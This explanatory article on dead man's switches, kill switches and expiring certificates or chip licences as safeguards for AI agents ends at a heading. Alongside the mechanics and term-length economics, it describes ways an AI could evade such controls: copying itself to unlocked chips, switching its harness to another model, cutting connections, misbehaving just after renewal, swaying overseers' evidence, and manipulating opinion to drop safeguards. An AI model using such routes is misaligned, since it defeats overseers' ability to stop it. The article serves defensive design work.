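# Dead man's switches and expiring identity certificates as safeguards for AI systems

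## What are dead man's switches and expiring certificates?

A dead man's switch is a device that stops a machine unless it keeps receiving a signal that all is well. The standard example is the pedal in a train cab, which the driver holds down for as long as the train moves. If the driver faints and releases the pedal, the traction power cuts out and the emergency brakes come on, even if nobody has noticed that the driver is ill.

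Some researchers want the same arrangement for artificial intelligence. An AI system would lose the ability to run, or to get into other computer systems, unless someone kept renewing its permission. One version puts the check in the chips that do the computing. Another puts it in the digital credentials that an AI system uses to identify itself to banks, databases and websites. These credentials expire after a set time unless someone renews them.

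Trains now need more than a pedal that the driver holds down, because an unconscious driver can slump onto it. Many have an alerter, a timer that sounds a warning and then triggers the brakes if the driver doesn't respond. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations, a "penalty" brake application happens automatically when the driver fails to respond to the alerter or loses proper contact with the deadman control. The railroad sets the timing, but it must consider the train's maximum speed and document its reasons. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) lists movements of the throttle, horn, bell and brake handles among the ordinary driving actions that reset the timer, and at least three of the automatic resets must work at all times.

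The software version works much like the alerter. A program counts down from a fixed number, and a short recurring message, the "heartbeat", resets the count. If the count reaches zero, the program acts. Computers have long used such timers, called watchdogs, to recover from crashes. Working software keeps resetting the watchdog, and if the software hangs, the watchdog reboots the machine. At zero, a safeguard for AI has to leave the system off until someone grants a new term, because a reboot would only start the system again. A term is the length of time, or the amount of computing, for which one authorisation is valid.

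In a dead man's switch, the heartbeat travels from the person in charge to the machine, but in many systems for AI agents it travels the other way. In *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a specification for how agents report their state, each agent sends a heartbeat at an interval it has declared in advance, and the server marks the agent "unreachable" after 2.5 intervals of silence. This threshold allows for one lost message plus some network delay; with a 30-second interval, it is 75 seconds. The server only changes a label and notifies observers, which is useful for monitoring but doesn't stop the agent. The agent may still be working, and its next message restores its status.

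### Orders, warning signs, silence and dates

People use "kill switch" loosely for all sorts of shutdown devices, so it helps to sort them by what sets them off.

A kill switch in the strict sense acts when someone triggers it, like the emergency-stop button on a factory machine. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes an "off-switch" as a mechanism for effectively shutting down an AI system, and the term normally means this kind of switch.

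A tripwire acts when a sensor or monitoring program detects a warning sign. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports NVIDIA's claim that its Sentry hardware design can quarantine an AI agent within milliseconds if the agent tries to leave its boundary. The warning sign can also be a level of capability. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) compares this kind of tripwire to a valve that opens when pressure gets too high, but notes that a system capable enough to trigger it may already be capable enough to prevent its own shutdown.

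A dead man's switch triggers when an expected signal doesn't arrive, while an expiring credential stops working on a set date. An example shows how the four devices differ. Suppose a freight company leaves an AI agent to book lorries and pay hauliers over a weekend, with all four devices fitted. A duty engineer resets the dead man's timer for the last time at 17:50 on Friday. At 18:00 a fire puts the office out of action, and nobody can reach the system until Monday.

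| Device | Acts on | What happens over the weekend |
|---|---|---|
| Kill switch | an order | Nothing. The people who could press it are out of reach. |
| Tripwire, set for any payment above $50,000 | a detected warning sign | Nothing, unless a payment exceeds the limit. Any number of $49,000 payments go through. |
| Dead man's switch, one-hour timer | silence | The agent stops at 18:50 on Friday. |
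| Credential for the bank, valid until midnight on Saturday | a date | The agent keeps running. From Sunday the bank refuses its payments. |

The agent may have been behaving well, in which case the company lost a weekend's freight to the dead man's switch for no benefit. A false suspension is a stop caused by a failed renewal when nothing was wrong with the system.

The dead man's switch and the credential differ less than the table suggests. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, mention credentials renewed by a heartbeat, which limit how long an agent keeps its authority after its controller disappears. If the bank credential lasted a minute instead of a day, and a person had to approve each renewal, it would be a dead man's switch on access to the bank. The person is essential because if a script resets the timer or renews the credential without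 anyone looking, neither device would act even if the operators were gone for a year.

Designers can also combine triggers. *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms* (2021), an early and fairly speculative proposal about artificial superintelligence, describes a component in every computing device that would react to either a broadcast kill signal or the absence of a regular "All-OK" signal. An AI would gain little by jamming the broadcasts, at least if both signals used the same channel, because the jamming would also block the All-OK signal.

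### When the safeguard itself breaks

A fail-safe system stops when its safeguard breaks, while a fail-open system keeps running without it. The difference often depends on the wiring. On a train whose driver must hold down a pedal, for example, the brakes may stay off only while current flows through a closed circuit. A broken wire then stops the train, just as lifting a foot off the pedal would. If the brakes instead need current to engage, a broken wire disables the pedal and the train keeps running, possibly without the driver knowing about the fault.

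Even railways allow exceptions to fail-safe behaviour. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Automated monitoring* rule lets a train with a defective alerter or deadman control continue to its next terminal with a warning tag in the cab. Someone who can apply the emergency brake has to ride along, or the driver has to stay in constant communication with a second crew member. By the next terminal or the next daily inspection, whichever comes first, the railroad has to repair the device or take the locomotive out of the lead. The rule therefore lets the device fail open, but requires a human substitute and sets a deadline. This seems a sensible compromise for a train. Whether it would suit AI depends on whether a human could do the failed device's job.

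The most likely fault in such a safeguard for an AI system is a lost network connection. When a renewal message cannot get through, a fail-safe design stops the system, which means it will sometimes be suspended needlessly. A fail-open design keeps the system running, which gives anyone who wants to escape the safeguard a reason to cut the connection. Despite its name, a fail-safe design can cause harm by stopping the system. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives the example of an AI that is driving, where something else has to take the wheel after a shutdown.

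The Soviet "dead hand" is a misleading precedent for dead man's switches for AI, though discussions of them often cite it. The system, officially called Perimeter, entered service in 1985 to guarantee retaliation if a nuclear strike killed the Soviet leadership. According to Valery Yarynich, one of its developers, a high official first had to switch it on in a crisis. If sensors then detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil, the system tested its links to the General Staff. If the links worked and perhaps 15 minutes to an hour passed without further signs of attack, it shut itself off. If the links were dead, it gave duty officers in a protected bunker the authority to launch. Accounts conflict on whether a launch could ever have been fully automatic, and some former officials denied that the Soviet Union deployed such a system at all.

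Either way, silence moves Perimeter towards action, whereas it stops a train. Strategists call the Soviet pattern fail-deadly. An AI safeguard that followed it would do something drastic when it lost contact with its overseers, instead of suspending the AI.

### Keys, signatures and certificates

Digital signatures prevent the freight agent from writing a later expiry date into its bank credential.

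Digital signatures rely on a key pair, two very large numbers that a computer generates together. The holder keeps one secret (the private key) and gives the other to anyone who wants it (the public key). The keys are mathematically related, but working out the private key from the public one would take an attacker impractically long. To sign a message, the holder's computer uses the message and the private key to calculate a third number, the signature. Anyone who has the message, the signature and the public key can then check whether the signature is valid. The check fails if even one character of the message has changed.

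A valid signature therefore shows that whoever made it could use the private key, and that the text has not changed since. It does not show that the text is true or that the right person used the key. Not knowing who used the key is a problem for an AI agent, because the agent's identity depends on that key. *InterSAGE* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents that deal with one another over the internet, lets the agent's program request signatures but not read the key. At the strictest of three protection levels, the key never leaves a sealed-off part of the hardware. This makes the key hard to steal but does not make the agent trustworthy, since a misbehaving agent can still request signatures.

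A public key is a number that does not identify its holder. A certificate is a signed digital statement that ties the key to a named holder until a stated date. The party that signs it is the issuer. *Upgrade or Switch* (2025) explains that on the web, certificate authorities issue certificates that bind public keys to domain names. The service that checks the certificate before granting access is the relying party, which in the freight example is the bank.

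*AESP* (2026), a proposed economic protocol for AI agents, specifies a certificate issued by the agent's human owner. The certificate contains the agent's identifier and public key, the owner's public key, the agent's permitted capabilities (such as making payments or negotiating), the most it may spend on its own, and creation and expiry times. The owner signs all these fields, so the signature check fails if the agent alters the expiry time. The relying party checks that the signature is genuine, that the certificate has not expired, and that the listed capabilities fall within the owner's policy.

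The relying party must already have the owner's public key from a source it trusts. Otherwise the agent could generate its own key pair, pose as its owner and sign itself a certificate. Because a certificate isn't secret, the agent must also show that it holds the private key matching the certificate, typically by signing a fresh random number that the relying party sends.

Renewal means that the issuer grants a new term by the time the old one ends. The issuer renews a certificate by signing a new one with later dates, and the old one expires unchanged. The issuer can also change the key at renewal. When this happens in InterSAGE, the agent gets a new key pair and a replacement certificate that preserves its identity.

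Revocation cancels a credential before its expiry date. The agent's certificate looks the same afterwards, so the relying party has to learn of the revocation some other way. Web browsers can consult a published list of revoked certificates or query a server about a single one. *Upgrade or Switch* argues that both methods are too slow for AI agents, which are created and shut down far more quickly than websites. A relying party with a correct clock can detect expiry without receiving any message. The exposure window is the time for which a compromised or misbehaving holder keeps its authorisation. Revocation can shorten this window if the relying party learns of it; otherwise, the window lasts until the certificate expires.

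Operators have many reasons to revoke an agent's credential that don't apply to a website's. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists, among others, the end of a task, a change of the underlying model, "poisoned" memory (false or hostile material in what the agent has stored) and abnormal patterns of calls. It also separates four states (registered, active, suspended and retired) so that operators can remove an agent's access without deleting the record of what it did.

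### What there is to stop

An AI agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it use tools, files and accounts. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, divides that software into a harness and a scaffold. The harness runs the agent's loop, in which the model plans a step, the harness turns the model's output into an action, and the result becomes the model's next input. The scaffold provides the particular tools, memory and services.

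The underlying model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A large model has billions of them. The weights are stored in a file that does nothing until chips load it and carry out the arithmetic. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough suitable chips can run the model.

The certificate normally belongs to the software around the model. According to *AI Identity* (2026), the main approach in the standards community has been to treat an agent as a "workload", a piece of running software, and to issue it either an X.509 certificate, the type websites use, or a signed token. The weights contain no private key or expiry date, and the same weights can run under many certificates at once or under none.

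### Stopping the computation and cutting the access

This is why a licence on the hardware and a certificate for the agent do such different things when they lapse. A chip that computes only while it holds a current licence stops the arithmetic. The model on that chip then does nothing at all, though a copy on some other chip may carry on. An expired identity certificate usually stops only the access. The bank turns the agent away, while the model goes on planning, reading local files and using any service that does not check certificates. (The "usually" covers agents that reach their model over the internet. If the company that runs the model is the one refusing the credential, the agent stops too.)

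*HearthNet* (2026), a system in which several AI agents run a smart home, includes a small demonstration of this. Its agents need a lease, a time-limited permission, to issue commands. When an agent restarts after a crash and reuses an expired lease, the coordinating agent rejects the command. The restarted agent keeps running, but it has to fetch the current state of the house and request a new authorisation. This is the desired behaviour in a smart home, but with a more capable agent we would want to know what else it might do after a refusal.

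NVIDIA's OpenShell, which runs agents in a closed-off environment called a sandbox, has a separate control for each kind of stop. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, restarting the sandbox issues new credentials and invalidates the old ones, while deleting the sandbox cuts off its supervisor so that a frozen agent cannot resume.

Stopping an agent's computation does not make expiring certificates unnecessary, because actions the agent has already started can continue without it. Zhu and Wang give an example in which an agent places a message in a remote queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider. Its controller then successfully cancels the task, revokes the agent's token and sees the local process exit. But the queue has already accepted the message, so a remote worker still turns the reservation into a real transaction.

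In their own tests, a late action of this sort got through in two runs where the controller only cancelled the task, and in one that only retired the authority at its source. Two runs that also placed a barrier at the receiving service blocked it. The test suite is small and its authors built it around this failure, so it shows that the failure can happen but gives little evidence of how often it does. Sub-agents make an agent harder to stop, since each one it has started may require a separate intervention.

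The freight company has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its dead man's switch stops the agent at 18:50 on Friday. A payment the agent queued at the bank at 18:40 still goes out on Monday morning, unless the bank rechecks the agent's authority when it pays.

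## Why make suspension the default?

Most of the political attention goes to kill switches. In late July 2026, members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would force developers to throttle, suspend or shut down AI systems at risk of causing catastrophic damage, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch, and why is it hard to build* (2026) reports that the bill would also let the Department of Homeland Security shut systems off. Smaller versions already exist, such as Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft described in Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). It lets an operator halt one agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs.

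All of these depend on an order. Somebody has to notice that a system has gone wrong, somebody with authority has to decide to stop it, and the order has to reach every machine running the system. If any of these steps fails, the system keeps running. The decision may also be slow. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) warns that it remains unclear who would activate the switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified.

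With a dead man's switch or an expiring credential, the same failures stop the system instead. Supporters claim three advantages: nobody has to detect the fault, no "off" signal has to get through, and the system stops if the people in charge do nothing, for whatever reason. Each claim is partly right, but all three depend on the unstated assumption that a system that has gone wrong will fail to obtain its next renewal.

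### Does anyone still have to notice?

*Dead-switches as AI safety tools*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, makes the first claim most directly: "You don't have to detect and react to a threat." The post's simplest design is a mechanical timer in the power supply of a group of chips, which cuts the power unless an operator resets it. With a one-week timer, an AI that seized control of its own systems would, in theory, have at most a week before losing power.

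This works on a train because a driver who faints also lets go of the pedal, so the fault itself stops the signal. A fault in an AI system usually leaves the signal intact. Suppose the freight company's agent starts paying hauliers that don't exist. The duty engineer will still reset the timer at the usual hour unless she looks at the payments and finds them odd. So somebody still has to detect the fault when the timer comes up for renewal. The post more or less implies this, since its switch should fire unless somebody "checks in and verifies that all is well".

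Making suspension the default mainly changes the burden of proof. Suppose the engineer sees four payments to a haulier she has never heard of, which might be a new supplier. Before pressing a kill switch, she would want to be fairly sure something was wrong, because on Monday she would have to explain why the lorries had stopped. To withhold a renewal, she only has to say that she could not confirm the payments were genuine. This is an advantage when the evidence is weak, as it often will be. But the advantage probably fades, because after two hundred uneventful renewals everybody expects her to sign and she has to explain a refusal.

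The claim holds without these qualifications for some faults. If someone steals the server, or the company that runs the agent collapses overnight, the fault itself interrupts the renewals.

### Systems nobody can reach

The second claim is that an "off" signal may not reach hidden or disconnected systems. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a dead man's switch inside AI chips because nobody can reliably send such a signal to a chip in an unknown location, behind physical shielding and without an internet connection. Software raises a similar problem. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI runs on phones, laptops and data-centre networks, and that "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down". In the news article *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND says that stopping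 AI in a single building could be "trivially easy" and might mean pulling a plug. According to the article, a global stop might go as far as shutting down the internet.

Expiry makes the search unnecessary. A stolen chip in a warehouse stops when its current permission runs out, even if nobody finds it. This seems the strongest of the three claims, because the chip or its owner must contact somebody to get the next licence, and that contact risks exposing a hidden system.

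However, expiry stops only what depends on the permission. A commenter on *Dead-switches as AI safety tools* pointed out that the switch would be useless against a model that had copied itself, or persuaded someone to copy it, to ordinary machines. The commenter added that anyone who could rule that out had probably solved alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend) and no longer needed the switch. That goes too far, since good computer security can make copying difficult even for a system with bad goals. The post's author gave a partial answer, that a model would get weaker at once if a switch cut off 60% of its chips, and might then struggle to copy itself. This doesn't help if the model was copied before the switch cut off the chips.

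An agent may not need a copy of its model, because it may be able to switch to another. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, explains in *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* that the harness, the software that runs the agent's loop, may be only 20 to 30 lines of code and can switch from one company's model to another's. If the first model loses its licence, the harness can send the same instructions to a second. The stop then covers the agent only if every model it can reach, or the harness itself, needs a licence.

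The other drawback is that a well-behaved system also stops if it loses its connection. Petrie therefore suggests licences that last for days, to give operators time to restore communications, with satellite links or couriers carrying storage devices as backups.

### When the people in charge do nothing

The claim about inaction appears early, in *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms*. The paper responds to two worries. Elon Musk worried that an artificial superintelligence could kill the few people with the authority to stop it, and the AI researcher Hugo de Garis worried that people might take bribes to sabotage a kill switch. The paper argues that dead man's switches could fire automatically if no humans were left or if anyone tampered with the mechanism.

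This is right for dead, ill or absent overseers, as long as a script isn't renewing for them. Bribery is a harder case. An official bribed to ignore a kill switch only has to do nothing, and nobody may ever find out. To keep an expiring system running, he has to sign every renewal, and each signature leaves a record. Default suspension therefore makes corruption more work and easier to trace, but a corrupt official can still defeat it by continuing to sign.

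Making suspension the default gives overruled staff only limited help. If a manager can forbid an engineer to press a kill switch, he can probably also tell her colleague to sign the renewal. Her refusal matters only if renewal requires her signature, and then she has a good deal of power herself. Another commenter on the LessWrong post imagined an insider using the threat of "virtual-death" to make an AI do what he wanted.

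The overseers may also remove the switch themselves. *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms* says that the easiest way round its safeguards would probably be to manipulate public opinion until humans gave them up voluntarily. Every false suspension would make that manipulation easier.

How far the hidden premise holds depends on the fault. The engineer will not renew a stolen server, and she will probably notice an agent that crashes and books nothing. But she will probably renew an agent that books lorries well and also pays one invented haulier a week. A capable AI may also be able to influence the evidence she relies on. The rest of the argument depends on q, the probability that a faulty system obtains its next renewal.

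### From an "All-OK" signal to metered licences

Proposals for AI have increasingly relied on suspension as the default. *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms*, published in December 2021, still presented the missing "All-OK" signal only as an alternative to the broadcast kill signal.

*Crypto-fed Computation* (2022), by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, proposed that high-powered chips should need a steady stream of cryptographic keys. Without new keys, a chip would drop to a small fraction of its capacity or stop. Because chips would be idle by default, a system that escaped control could not keep running unless it also took over the source of the keys. The supplier could also track computing use, since it would know how many keys went where. For some uses, Aguirre preferred a slowdown to a full stop, so that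 running processes would continue slowly instead of being cut off.

He acknowledged that chip design was not his field, and he asked readers for better schemes. He also admitted that a chip might request more keys than it needed and save the credit for later, and that buyers who disliked the control could buy hardware without the lock.

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) credit Aguirre with the idea and list it among several uses for hardware that obeys mathematically proven rules. Their "throttled AI" runs on a "crypto drip" of tokens, which a regulator could issue to an approved project for distribution among its machines. In another version, the tokens expire soon after issue, so the issuer can shut down everything that depends on them by halting the supply. Quick expiry would also address Aguirre's worry about saved-up credit, since hoarded tokens would become useless.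 The paper also proposes "mortal AI", software with a built-in date after which the hardware will not run it. A fixed date removes the risk of errors in renewal, but it shuts down good systems as well as bad ones.

Tegmark and Omohundro compare expiring tokens to a precaution used with dangerous bacteria. Scientists breed the bacteria to need a chemical that the world outside the laboratory lacks, so that any that escape die. The comparison holds for chips with the lock, but an escaped AI would find plenty of ordinary chips that need no tokens. The proposal also needs hardware that does not exist yet, and the paper lists a framework for building it among its unsolved problems.

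Axios reports that by 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had proposed AI chips that would not run without a valid "operating license".

Aguirre returned to the idea in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay he first published in November 2023 as "Close the Gates" and had completely rewritten by March 2025. In the chapter *How to not build AGI*, a "governor" (by default the company that sells the chips) licenses a set amount of training or use. The governor can measure this in hours, arithmetic operations or tokens (the fragments of text that a language model processes). Once that amount is used up, the user needs a new licence. If the increments are small, the governor can turn a model off by withholding the next licence.

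One proposal, in a footnote, is to split the power so that a licence needs signatures from N of M governors. If three of five must sign, licensing can continue when two governors are ill, but also when two object. Metering has also taken on a broader purpose since 2022, as part of a plan for legal limits on the computing that goes into any AI system, backed by hardware controls.

The proposals vary in how long one permission should last. Aguirre wants small increments, Tegmark and Omohundro want "a short time", Petrie suggests days, and the LessWrong post uses a week as its example. None of them derives a figure.

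### How long should a term be?

Suppose a fault is equally likely to arise at any moment in a term of length L, and the next renewal always catches it, so that q = 0. The fault can last from almost no time, if it arises just before expiry, to almost the whole term, if it arises just after a renewal. On average it lasts L/2. With a 24-hour term, the mean exposure window is 12 hours and the longest is 24.

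Now let each renewal miss the fault with probability q, independently of the ones before. The faulty system runs out its current term, which takes L/2 on average. With probability q it gets another full term, with probability q² a second one, and so on. The sum q + q² + q³ + … equals q/(1 − q), so:

mean exposure = L/2 + L × q/(1 − q) = L(1 + q) / (2(1 − q))

| Chance that a renewal misses the fault (q) | Mean exposure with a 24-hour term |
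|---|---|
| 0 | 12 hours |
| 0.5 | 36 hours |
| 0.9 | 228 hours (nine and a half days) |

The average hides some long runs. At q = 0.9, about 35% of faulty systems are still running after ten renewals.

The designer can therefore shorten exposure with shorter terms or better checks. Lowering q from 0.9 to 0.5 cuts the exposure by a factor of more than six. To get the same result at q = 0.9 with shorter terms alone, the company would have to renew about every four hours instead of every day. Shortening the term may also push q up, because an engineer who has to approve six renewals a day will probably look at each one less carefully than she would look at a single daily renewal.

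### The price of false suspensions

Under the formula so far, the shortest possible term is best, but every renewal also carries a risk of false suspension. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that suddenly losing a model could disrupt a company's workflows overnight, even if the model was stopped for safety reasons.

Let p be the probability that the renewal of a healthy system fails, and C the cost of the false suspension that follows. A term of L hours means 1/L renewals an hour, so false suspensions cost pC/L an hour on average. On the other side, let λ be the number of faults per hour and h the harm that a faulty system does in each hour it runs. At q = 0 a fault lasts L/2 on average and faults cost λhL/2 an hour. The total is:

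cost per hour = pC/L + λhL/2

A longer term lowers the first part and raises the second. The total is smallest where the two parts are equal, which gives the best term:

L = √(2pC/(λh))

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one renewal in a thousand fails at the freight company (p = 0.001) and each false suspension costs $50,000. The agent develops a serious fault once every two years on average, so λ is 0.5 faults a year, or 0.5/8,760 an hour. If a faulty agent does $20,000 of damage an hour, the best term is about 9.4 hours.

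| Term | False suspensions, cost per year | Harm from faults, per year | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $438,000 | $5,000 | $443,000 |
| 9.4 hours | $47,000 | $47,000 | $94,000 |
| 24 hours | $18,000 | $120,000 | $138,000 |
| 1 week | $3,000 | $840,000 | $843,000 |

Nobody knows these quantities precisely for a real AI system, least of all λ and h, but the term doesn't have to be exact. One twice or half as long as the best term costs only 25% more. The square root also reduces the effect of errors in the inputs. If a faulty agent did a hundred times as much damage per hour, the best term would be a tenth as long, or about 56 minutes.

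Imperfect checks shorten the best term as well. For q above zero, L is multiplied by √((1 − q)/(1 + q)), which reduces the freight company's term from 9.4 hours to 5.4 at q = 0.5 and to 2.1 at q = 0.9. The company should therefore repeat a worse check more often, but only if each repetition is a fresh chance to catch the fault.

However, p depends on the term. A three-hour network failure does no harm if the engineer starts trying to renew two days before a licence runs out, but it stops an agent whose licence lasts only two hours. This is why Petrie's licences last for days, and it favours somewhat longer terms than the formula gives.

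### Faults that always pass, and harm that comes early

The assumption most likely to fail is independence. Suppose the company renews the agent each day if it passes the same automated test. An agent with a fault the test can't detect will keep passing for as long as the company uses that test.

Suppose half of all faulty agents always pass the check and the other half always fail. A newly faulty agent then has a 50% chance of renewal, and putting q = 0.5 into the formula gives a mean exposure of 36 hours. But if only an outside audit catches the agents that always pass, 90 days after the fault begins, the true mean is 1,086 hours, or about 45 days. Cutting the term from 24 hours to one lowers the mean only to 1,080 hours and causes 24 times as many false suspensions. Without the audit, the mean would be infinite whatever the term. In this situation the company should spend its money on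 a different kind of check.

Faults also may not occur at random. If the company installs software updates straight after each renewal, or an AI waits until just after a renewal to misbehave, a fault can last the whole term. With q still at zero, mean exposure is then L instead of L/2, and the freight company's best term falls from 9.4 hours to 6.6.

The formula also assumes that harm builds up evenly, at h dollars an hour. If a faulty agent empties the company's bank account in its first ten minutes, a 9.4-hour term has less than a 2% chance of expiring before the theft is complete. Raising that chance to 50% would take a 20-minute term, and false suspensions would then cost the company about $1.3 million a year. *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms* traces the worry about speed to the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the writer Vernor Vinge, who argued that a machine could act before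 humans had time to respond. The paper replies that stricter product-safety rules could limit the damage in advance. The freight company could do this by capping what the agent can pay out in a day, which the bank could enforce from the first payment.

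## How do expiring credentials work for an AI agent?

The freight company can write a payment cap into its agent's credential, next to the expiry date. That credential lasted a day in the weekend example, but current designs for AI agents use much shorter terms. *AI Agent Identity Is Being Solved Backwards* (Artis, 2026) sets a default of five minutes, and a sample policy in *From Persistent to Ephemeral*, a post on the security blog Unmitigated Risk, sets 30 minutes. Nobody can review an agent's work every five minutes, so software grants the renewals, and the scheme's value depends mostly on what that software checks.

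### From start-up to expiry

Suppose the freight agent works from 08:00 to 18:00 on a Tuesday. Its identity credential lasts 30 minutes, and its separate payment credential lasts five minutes.

At 08:00 the company's orchestrator, the program that launches its agents, starts the agent's harness on a server. A helper program on the server checks which software has just started and sends the issuer evidence of it (a form of attestation). The orchestrator doesn't give the harness a password, because any other program that found the password could pose as the agent. The server generates a key pair and keeps the private key, which the harness can use without the model ever needing to see it.

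The issuer compares the evidence with its rules. In Unmitigated Risk's version, a rule can require a particular user, model and provider, and it sets the agent's name, its permissions and how long the credential lasts. If the evidence matches no rule, the issuer refuses to issue a credential, and the agent starts the day without one.

Most of these designs build on SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), a standard that gives each workload a name in a common format and a signed document to prove it. SPIFFE's companion software can issue these documents automatically and replace them often, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards. Artis would give every running copy of an agent its own SPIFFE name, which would also record the task and the orchestrator and never be reused.

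SPIFFE works best inside one organisation, because the issuer has to know and control the servers. The bank can't inspect the freight company's servers, so it has to decide whether to trust the company's issuer. A SPIFFE document identifies the agent but doesn't list what it may do.

For permissions, the agent needs an access token. The usual standard is OAuth, which people use when they let an app read their calendar without giving it their password. At 08:10 the agent wants to pay a haulier. The harness proves its identity to an authorisation server, which the company or the bank may run, and asks for permission to make payments. The server checks its policy and issues a token that names the bank as its recipient, limits the agent to approved hauliers and a daily total, and expires at 08:15. The server signs the token with a private key that the agent never holds. It could also refuse the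 request, for example if the freight manager had withdrawn her consent.

The token should record whom the agent acts for. South describes a token that identifies both the person who delegated the authority and the agent. The bank can then refuse if either has lost the right to pay, and its log shows that the agent made the payment for the manager. If the manager had given the agent her own password, the bank couldn't tell the two apart, and the agent could keep logging in as her after its own credential lapsed. According to NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by the US standards agency, giving personal or company credentials to agents has quickly become common.

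At 08:11 the token reaches the bank, the relying party. The bank should check the token's signature, date and scope, that it names the bank as recipient, and that the sender holds the agent's private key. An ordinary OAuth token is a "bearer" token, which works for anyone who copies it. An extension called DPoP (Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession) ties the token to a key, so the harness has to sign each request and a thief with only the token can't use it. The bank makes the final check, so if it accepts requests without a valid token, refusals earlier in the chain don't protect it.

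### A hundred and nineteen renewals

At 08:13 the harness requests a new token, which the issuer can refuse to grant. Under Artis' rules, the new token cannot have wider permissions than the old one. The agent's private key stays where it was. If the agent needs a token all day and each five-minute token runs its full term, it will have used 120 tokens by 18:00, which means 119 renewals.

A five-minute term protects well against stolen credentials but poorly against an agent that behaves badly. If a thief copies a token but not the key, the thief can't renew it, and access ends within five minutes. In the earlier formula, q, the chance that a faulty holder gets its next renewal, is then close to zero. But the real agent still has its key and its place on the approved list when it starts paying hauliers that don't exist. If the software checks only those things, q is close to one, and the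 agent could keep making the payments for weeks.

Artis also proposes a maximum number of renewals. A limit of eleven would stop the freight agent after an hour, and somebody would then have to authorise a new task. This seems the natural place for a human check, although the company could bypass the check by having the orchestrator start a new task every hour.

Renewing this often also causes false suspensions. If one renewal in a thousand failed, as in the earlier example, and every failure stopped the agent, it would stop on about one working day in nine. Renewing two minutes early helps only with brief faults. In a comment on the Unmitigated Risk post, Mark Novak pointed out that the service verifying the evidence would probably need "six-nines reliability", which allows about 32 seconds of downtime a year. That may be stricter than necessary for agents that renew early, but new agents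 couldn't start while the service was down.

At 18:00 the orchestrator shuts the agent down and the renewals stop. The last payment token expires by 18:05 and the identity credential by 18:30, and nobody has to notify the bank. The harness should delete the private key, though the key is of little use without a current credential.

Artis calculates what this saves. If agents finish their tasks in two minutes but hold 15-minute tokens, each token stays valid for 13 minutes after the work is done. For 100 agents each running 1,000 cycles a day, Artis puts the total excess at 21,666 agent-hours a day. The 13 minutes per task are right, but a thousand two-minute cycles take more than 33 hours, so the daily maximum is closer to 15,600 agent-hours. Artis' own five-minute tokens would stay valid for three minutes after the task, unless the issuer also cancels them when it ends.

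### Where the idea came from

Early proposals focused more on identifying agents than on making their permissions expire. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) addresses the problem that people may not know whom to contact when an AI system malfunctions. It proposes an ID for each "instance", roughly one chat session with one user. The ID would contain a unique identifier and information such as safety documents, past incidents and links to any other instances that the instance created or that created it.

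Chan and colleagues describe a scenario in which an agent that makes shopping and media recommendations starts spamming discussion forums. Any one forum can cancel the agent's access, but the agent can move on to the next. With an ID, several forums can report the same agent to the company that runs it, which can then investigate and use a kill switch on the right agent. They acknowledge that the company may not respond, and that people who run their own models have no such company to issue the ID.

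They also wanted services to stay open to agents without IDs, perhaps with limits on how much those agents could do. That condition is reasonable for an experiment, but it would undermine a credential meant to work as a dead man's switch. An agent whose ID had lapsed could stop presenting it and continue under the limits for anonymous agents.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, including Alan Chan, 2025) proposes credentials that let a service verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person has permitted the action. The credentials would extend OAuth and its companion OpenID Connect instead of requiring a new system. In the paper's example, an agent logs into a medical portal with a doctor's ordinary credentials, and the portal treats it as able to do everything the doctor can. The agent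 can only read text, so it recommends a diagnosis without considering a specialist's video assessment. A credential that listed the agent's limits would have let the portal request a human review.

Tobin South, the paper's first author, then led the OpenID Foundation's white paper. It concludes that existing standards work well for an agent that uses several tools inside one company, but much less well across companies or when the agent works for hours after its user has left. It describes revocation as "largely unsolved" when agents pass authority to one another. The foundation is developing a Shared Signals Framework, which lets one service notify others almost immediately that it has withdrawn a credential.

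NIST is running a project on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. In its post, NIST describes most of the problems as old ones, such as shared passwords, keys that never expire and permissions that are too broad, and argues that many of the tools to fix them already exist. It has a draft on managing tokens and plans further guidance, so there is no finished NIST standard for agents yet.

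One group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, is working on identities for workloads that span several systems. Another specification, Transaction Tokens, would carry the details of an authorisation along a chain of people and agents. Anybody can also submit an individual proposal. One of these, Sharif's *draft-sharif-agent-identity-framework-01*, describes an "agent passport" that a service can verify offline. Offline checks miss revocations, so the passport needs an early expiry date.

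### What carries on after the date

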